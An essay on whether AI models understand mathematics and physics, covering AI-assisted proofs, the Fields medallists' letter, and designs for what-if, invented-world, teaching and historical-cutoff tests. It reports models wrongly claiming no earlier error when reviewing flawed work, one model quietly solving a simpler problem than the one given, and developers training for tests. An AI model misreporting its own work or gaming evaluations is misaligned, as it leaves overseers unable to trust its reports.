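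In November the two proved blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says that their proof took one of the routes experts had expected. The proof builds an approximate solution on a computer and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

Gowers had written that the strongest theorems proved by models were mainly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples. That was a fair description in August, but it no longer holds now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. The hypothesis concerns infinitely many cases and turned out to be true, so no single counterexample could have settled it.

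Gowers's explanation holds up better than the pattern. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, and wide knowledge is one of the two strengths that Gowers listed. Alpöge chose the direction at the start, but Claude then made good suggestions in areas he did not know well, which suggests that by then Claude was doing much of the judging of which approaches to pursue. Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The method in that solution was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and it set off a flurry of new work once people understood it. Whether the Riemann proof is like that depends partly on what mathematicians can do with it.

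### Combining ideas and building theories

A common view of these results is that models combine existing ideas but don't create new theories. Gowers wrote in May that when a model's argument looked clever, it often turned out to have precedents, so people could still comfort themselves that models were only putting known things together. He added that a lot of good human mathematics is done the same way. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was always a residue of the work rather than its main product.

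The first half of the claim, that models combine existing ideas, is mostly right. The fluid proofs extended known approaches, and the Riemann proof adapts Stepanov's approach. But it would be too strong to say that models only combine existing ideas, since Rajagopal could find no precedent for the model's sets and Alpöge was amazed by the chain of √X lifts.

The second half also fits the record so far. In each of these cases, people had already posed the question and defined the concepts that the model used to help answer it. Developing a theory also requires deciding which concepts are worth defining and which questions are worth asking. In May, Gowers wondered how models would cope in areas of mathematics where one starts with a group of related ideas and explores where they lead, because that takes a sense of what is interesting.

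There is a little evidence that AI systems can notice when a result is worth keeping, though that is far short of founding a field. In August Anthropic described a new result about the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude came across the result while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis, and volunteered to write a paper about it.

The Riemann proof may yet contain a new theory. If mathematicians can extract a general notion of multiplicity for whole numbers from it, they will probably use that notion on other problems. The concept would then have come from work in which the model played a large part.

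But the lack of new theories shows a limit on what models have contributed, and is only weak evidence that they don't understand existing ones. Very few people who understand Newtonian mechanics have ever invented a theory, and exams don't require it. Kuhn thought the main thing a student learns is how to treat a new problem like an old one. Huygens also combined ideas when he saw a swinging rod as a collection of Galileo's pendulums. A solver that combines distant parts of a subject, and adapts them so that they work, shows the kind of competence that philosophers who stress connections and unification associate with understanding.

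### Proofs that nobody has digested

Mathematicians worry most about a separate question, whether people understand the proofs. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published. They accept that models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, they write, solving a famous problem was a certain sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook.

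*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), explains why solving an open problem used to be a reliable sign of understanding. It distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, explain to each other and use again. The two nearly always came together, because no human being could construct a hugely complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI systems can produce a logical proof without producing an intelligible one.

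Mancoridis and colleagues raised the same difficulty about giving models exams designed for people. Solving a problem was a good test of whether the mathematical community had learned something, as long as its members did the solving.

The Riemann proof shows how large the gap can be between constructing a proof and explaining it. Alpöge produced a written version, which passed 250,000 pages, and decided that it would be inappropriate to post it. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number not equal to ½ is either greater or less than ½. Someone explaining a proof would leave such things out. A system that can construct the argument but can't tell which parts a reader needs lacks something that Hills and Ylikoski count as part of understanding, though nobody seems to have asked Claude for a short account.

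People have started on the work. The cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 removed more than 99.5 per cent of the text, so the ideas accounted for very little of the original length. A shorter text isn't always clearer, and the edition that its makers call readable has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove outright.

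A readable paper alongside a checked proof does not always help readers understand that proof either. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its own Navier–Stokes result in September does not match the written one. The mismatch does not make the theorem less true, but a reader who follows the written argument does not learn why the checked one works. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 does not describe how it added 36 and 59.

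Some mathematicians disagree with the medallists about what problems are for. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that mathematicians lie along a spectrum from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those, like him, who value understanding as a way to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb.

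Nguyen's example is fair, but people wrote those pages, and each part had an author who could explain it. None of this settles whether the models understand, because the signatories are talking about what people gain from a proof. A model could perfectly understand an argument that no person has yet followed.

The speed of the results may also affect whether new theories appear. A few days before the first blow-up proofs, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the methods they expected to develop while working on it. If AI provides an answer that nobody can learn from before those methods exist, fewer people may have a reason to develop them.

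### Research problems in physics

Tao also pointed out that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct use in physics, because weather forecasters and others who simulate fluids already know from experience where their methods work. Since no real fluid moves infinitely fast, a physicist would take a blow-up as a sign that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. The proofs do not test whether an AI model would draw that conclusion. Lean can check what follows from a set of equations, but not whether they are the right ones for a river or a hinged sign. On De Regt's account, much of a physicist's understanding lies in deciding which equations fit a given system.

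Reproducing a published result is weaker evidence than solving an open problem, since the model may have read the paper. The problems that Woodward and colleagues adapted from physics papers, and the easy research questions in QFT-Bench, also isolate one result and specify exactly what to calculate. The physicists who wrote the original papers had to choose the question, decide what to leave out, and judge whether the result made sense.

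Hell and Thiele's problems about unfamiliar theories of gravity come closer to research, because most had no published solution. When Claude Opus 4.6 adapted a known trick to one of those theories, it did something like what ChatGPT did with Rajagopal's sets. When it left out the ripples in an extra field, it solved a simpler problem than the one it was given. A proof checker might well have passed that work, because the algebra can be correct even when part of the physics is missing.

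## Tests that could tell recall from grasp

A test can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results. Solving an open problem is informative because a solver that only recalls stored solutions would fail.

Suppose a system either has a structural grasp of mechanics or matches surface features. The odds are the number of times more likely the first explanation is than the second. After a pass,

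new odds = old odds × (chance that a system with grasp passes) / (chance that a surface matcher passes).

The numbers in this example are invented. On an ordinary exercise, a system that understands the theory passes 95 per cent of the time and a surface matcher 90 per cent. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a system understands the theory by only 95/90, or about 1.06. On an altered exercise, such as one with a rod in place of the string and bob, the rates are 90 and 30 per cent. A pass now multiplies the odds by 3, and three independent passes multiply them by 27, enough to move someone from even odds to about 96 per cent confidence that the system understands the theory. It would take 61 independent passes on ordinary exercises to move the odds as far.

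Failures also change the odds that a system has grasp. A system with grasp fails the altered exercise 10 per cent of the time and a surface matcher fails it 70 per cent of the time, so a failure divides the odds by 7. Two passes and a failure multiply them by 9/7, or about 1.3, so the examiner learns little from that result.

Related questions shift the odds less than unrelated ones. Suppose all three altered exercises are about hinged rods, and 30 per cent of surface matchers have stored the formula for a rod. Those systems pass every rod exercise, and the rest fail every one. A surface matcher's chance of passing all three is therefore 30 per cent, the same as its chance of passing one. The three passes together multiply the odds by 3 at most, and adding more rod exercises doesn't raise that limit.

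Nobody knows these rates in practice, because nobody knows language models' mistakes as well as teachers know the human mistakes behind keystone sets. An examiner can still use traps like those of Ran and colleagues, because a solver that always used the usual method would fail every one.

The rates also change when developers train for the test. After practising on thousands of altered exercises, a surface matcher might pass 85 per cent of them. A pass would then multiply the odds by 90/85, which is 1.06 again. The practice may instead have given the system a grasp of the theory, but the examiner can no longer tell which happened from these exercises. The examiner needs to alter exercises in a way that the developers didn't train for.

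### Facts, reasons and what-ifs

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) plan an exam based on their collaborator de Regt's account of understanding. Like Ylikoski, they judge understanding by performance, for machines as well as people. Their exam asks what the facts are, why something happens, and what would happen if things were different.

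The particle physicist Sascha Caron sketched such a test for the simple pendulum in a 2023 talk, *Examining the Scientific Understanding of Large Language Models in Particle Physics*. It has ten factual questions worth 1 point each, ten explanation questions worth 3 and ten what-if questions worth 6. A system that answered all the factual and explanation questions correctly but none of the what-if questions would score 40 out of 100.

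Some what-if questions are easier to answer from memory than others, although the weights are based on the assumption that what-if questions are the hardest kind. In one of Caron's examples, the string is twice as long, and anyone with the formula can work out what would happen. In another, the string is elastic, so the bob would bounce as well as swing, which can't be worked out from the formula. Barman and colleagues distinguish between changing a quantity already in the model and changing something outside it. Only the second kind of change is likely to be too hard for a solver that has just the formula.

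A harder example concerns orbits. If gravity fell as the cube of distance instead of the square, would a planet's circular orbit still be stable? Let r be the planet's distance from its star, h its angular momentum per kilogram, and k/r³ the star's pull per kilogram. Then

r″ = h²/r³ − k/r³ = (h² − k)/r³.

The first term comes from the planet's motion around the star and the second from the star's pull. In a circular orbit the two balance, so h² = k. If a collision speeds the planet up slightly along its path, h² becomes larger than k, and the planet moves outwards for ever. If the collision slows it down, the planet falls into the star. The orbit is therefore unstable. Under real gravity the pull is k/r², which weakens more slowly with distance than h²/r³ does, so a planet that strays inwards or outwards moves back towards its orbit.

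A system could answer this question from memory, because many mechanics textbooks include the result. To make that less likely, the examiner can add a weak second pull towards the star, cr, which grows with distance:

r″ = (h² − k)/r³ − cr.

Circular orbits are now stable because, when the planet moves outward, the first term pushes it out less and the second pulls it in more. A solver that has only memorized the rule that inverse-cube orbits are unstable will get this wrong.

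A system with a good grasp of the theory can also lose marks on what-if questions, because they are often vague. One question on Caron's list is what would happen to a pendulum without gravity. A bob released from rest would stay where it was, but one that was already moving would circle the pivot at constant speed. A system that gave one of these answers would lose marks if the answer key listed only the other.

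The score that counts as good enough depends on what the understanding is for. De Jong and De Haro (2025) extend the what-if approach to technology in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*. They point out that a taxi driver can understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it, so operators and designers need to be able to answer different what-if questions.

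Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. But they also suggest using such tests to train models, which would make those tests much less informative.

### Trials of what-if questions

No one seems to have run a full trial of the benchmark. When the podcast Brain Inspired interviewed de Regt in November 2025, it said he and his colleagues had begun working on whether such a benchmark was possible.

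In his 2023 talk, Caron showed an informal test of GPT-4, a model that is now long out of date. He asked it why the Higgs boson does not decay directly into photons. GPT-4 chose the option that photons have only a small direct coupling to the Higgs, although its explanation correctly described an indirect decay through other particles. After Caron objected several times, it switched to the option that photons have the wrong properties, such as mass and charge, so its mark would have depended on when he stopped questioning it.

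Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, put 220 open-ended what-if questions to six leading models. About half the questions were on science and technology, and the team drew on sources such as the website xkcd What If. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 65 out of 100. Half the score depends on how well an answer covers a list of points written for that question. The other half depends on whether the answer clearly states how one thing leads to another, so a clearly stated mistake can earn credit. The total is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has the physics right.

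*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) is a closer test for physics. Zhang described three worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics. The models had to work out the rules from 10 to 12 observations, write them in a form others could apply, and predict what would happen in new situations. They passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

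In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to using ordinary physics. The force-and-velocity world shows how this can happen. There, a steady push moves a crate at a steady speed, so pushing for twice as long moves it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, a crate that starts from rest on a frictionless floor goes four times as far. A solver that wrongly uses Newton's laws will therefore still be right that the crate goes further, but wrong about how much further.

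Under de Regt's criterion, correctly predicting the direction of a change without calculating is a sign that a theory is intelligible. But a model can do this without using the invented law if ordinary physics predicts the same direction. To test whether the model used the invented law, an examiner has to ask for the size of the change or choose cases where the law and ordinary physics predict different directions.

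The low pass rates are not strong evidence that the models failed to grasp the theory, because a run had to succeed at all three stages and the models had to find the laws as well as use them, as in NewtonBench. The models' failure to notice their own mistakes is more worrying. When Zhang asked them to review their work, they wrongly reported no earlier error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one.

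Tests set in invented worlds remain more useful than most tests when developers train models for them, because an examiner can always make up another law. But a model trained on thousands of such worlds may learn which changes examiners often make, such as a new exponent in a familiar formula, and try those first.

### Teaching as a test

Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. A machine teaches a human student a theory and its qualitative consequences. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the machine passes. Krenn and colleagues consider a machine to understand a theory if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert.

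Good teaching alone does not show understanding, because a well-written textbook can teach a student mechanics without understanding it. The referee's questions to the teacher are meant to catch this, so they provide most of the evidence, but a system can answer familiar questions from memory. Barman and colleagues add that a teacher and a student who are wrong in the same way would be indistinguishable, and so would pass.

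A system that responds to a particular student gives better evidence of understanding than one that recites a good lecture. Suppose a student predicts that a denser rod will swing faster. The system has to find out why she thinks so and choose a case that exposes the mistake. This test is most informative when the mistake is unusual, because the training text probably contains many corrections of common ones.

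Krenn and colleagues also treat the ability to explain something as necessary for truly understanding it, even when it is far beyond what human experts know. That is doubtful, because many good physicists teach badly and, if Kuhn is right, some of what they know is tacit. The student matters too, since nobody could teach general relativity to a six-year-old in an afternoon. A machine with a very long argument might be just as unable to teach it to human experts.

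Barman and colleagues object that a poor student could make a capable teacher fail, and that the result depends on the referee. In their version, the student takes different tests on the same material before and after the lessons, and the teacher takes a separate test. This measures teaching better, but it drops the idea that successful teaching shows that the teacher understands. Neither group reports having run its test.

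If developers rewarded a system for high ratings from referees, it would learn to write explanations that people like. Barman and colleagues warn that training for user satisfaction can lead to vague or incorrect answers. It is harder to improve a student's results on unfamiliar problems with explanations that are merely appealing, although a system can still teach to the exam, as people do.

### A model that has read nothing after 1911

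In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it would discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A model that succeeded could not have recalled the theory.

The attempts so far have mostly failed, as 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, drawing on an article in Nature. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He gave it descriptions of experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One answer described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without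 connecting the phenomena.

Even the one promising answer is hard to interpret. A reader who knows about light quanta will notice it among many failed ones, while a physicist in 1900 might have passed over it. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment in which someone in a closed, accelerating lift can't tell the acceleration from gravity. That was one of the main ideas behind general relativity, so the model no longer had to find it. Krenn and colleagues had already warned that in rediscovery, people who know what they are looking for can build hints into the data or the program without noticing.

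Later knowledge also gets into the training text. In the notes to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla writes that the standard version of the model had seen some text from after 1900, and presents a stricter version without it. Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained on physics texts written before 1905. Those could include Max Planck's 1900 work introducing energy quanta and Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 work, which contains much of the mathematics of special relativity. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, talkie, on English text from before 1931. According to 张, it could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s because old documents are often misdated.

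A cheaper approach is to test a modern model on disguised historical cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such an experiment with a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to identify which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, for instance Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the original names and 48 per cent when the researchers replaced them, where guessing would give 50. The exception was relativity, on which the model scored 100 per cent under either condition because it could recognise the expression 1/√(1 − v²) even with different symbols.

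Recall can't be the whole explanation for this, because the researchers invented two of the five episodes, and on those the score still fell from 83 to 25 per cent. The model had no history to remember, so the names must have helped in some other way. They may have given away the answer, or they may have shown what the quantities were, which a physicist would also need to know. A disguise can therefore make a system fail even if it understands the theory.

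Failing the cutoff test is weak evidence against grasp, simply because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system with a full grasp of the physics of 1911 has a 1 per cent chance of finding general relativity, and a system that only matches surface patterns has a 0.1 per cent chance. A success would multiply the odds of grasp by 10, but a failure would lower them by less than 1 per cent. The models were also small and trained on little text. *Introducing talkie* reports 260 billion tokens of training text, and Olmo 3 used about 23 times as much in its first training stage alone.

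Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects language models of any size to fail the cutoff test. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and that nobody can deduce a theory's premises because deduction starts from them. Einstein therefore had to invent a hypothesis that would explain the facts, and Zahavy thinks language models are incapable of this third kind of reasoning. The argument about Einstein is convincing, but it does not show what a model can do. Zahavy also accepts that a model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises. That is most of what a student of relativity has to learn, so a model could fail the cutoff test for the reason Zahavy gives and still understand the theory after reading it.

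*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing AI systems with both historical cutoffs and artificial worlds that have hidden laws. If the systems passed these tests but still found no comparable new theory of the real world, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

Developers have already started training models for the cutoff test. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The people who design the rewards for such training know the modern explanations, so the rewards can guide a model towards them even if its training text never mentions them. An examiner would then need a discovery that the developers had not used, and there are far fewer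 of those than there are ways to alter a mechanics exercise.
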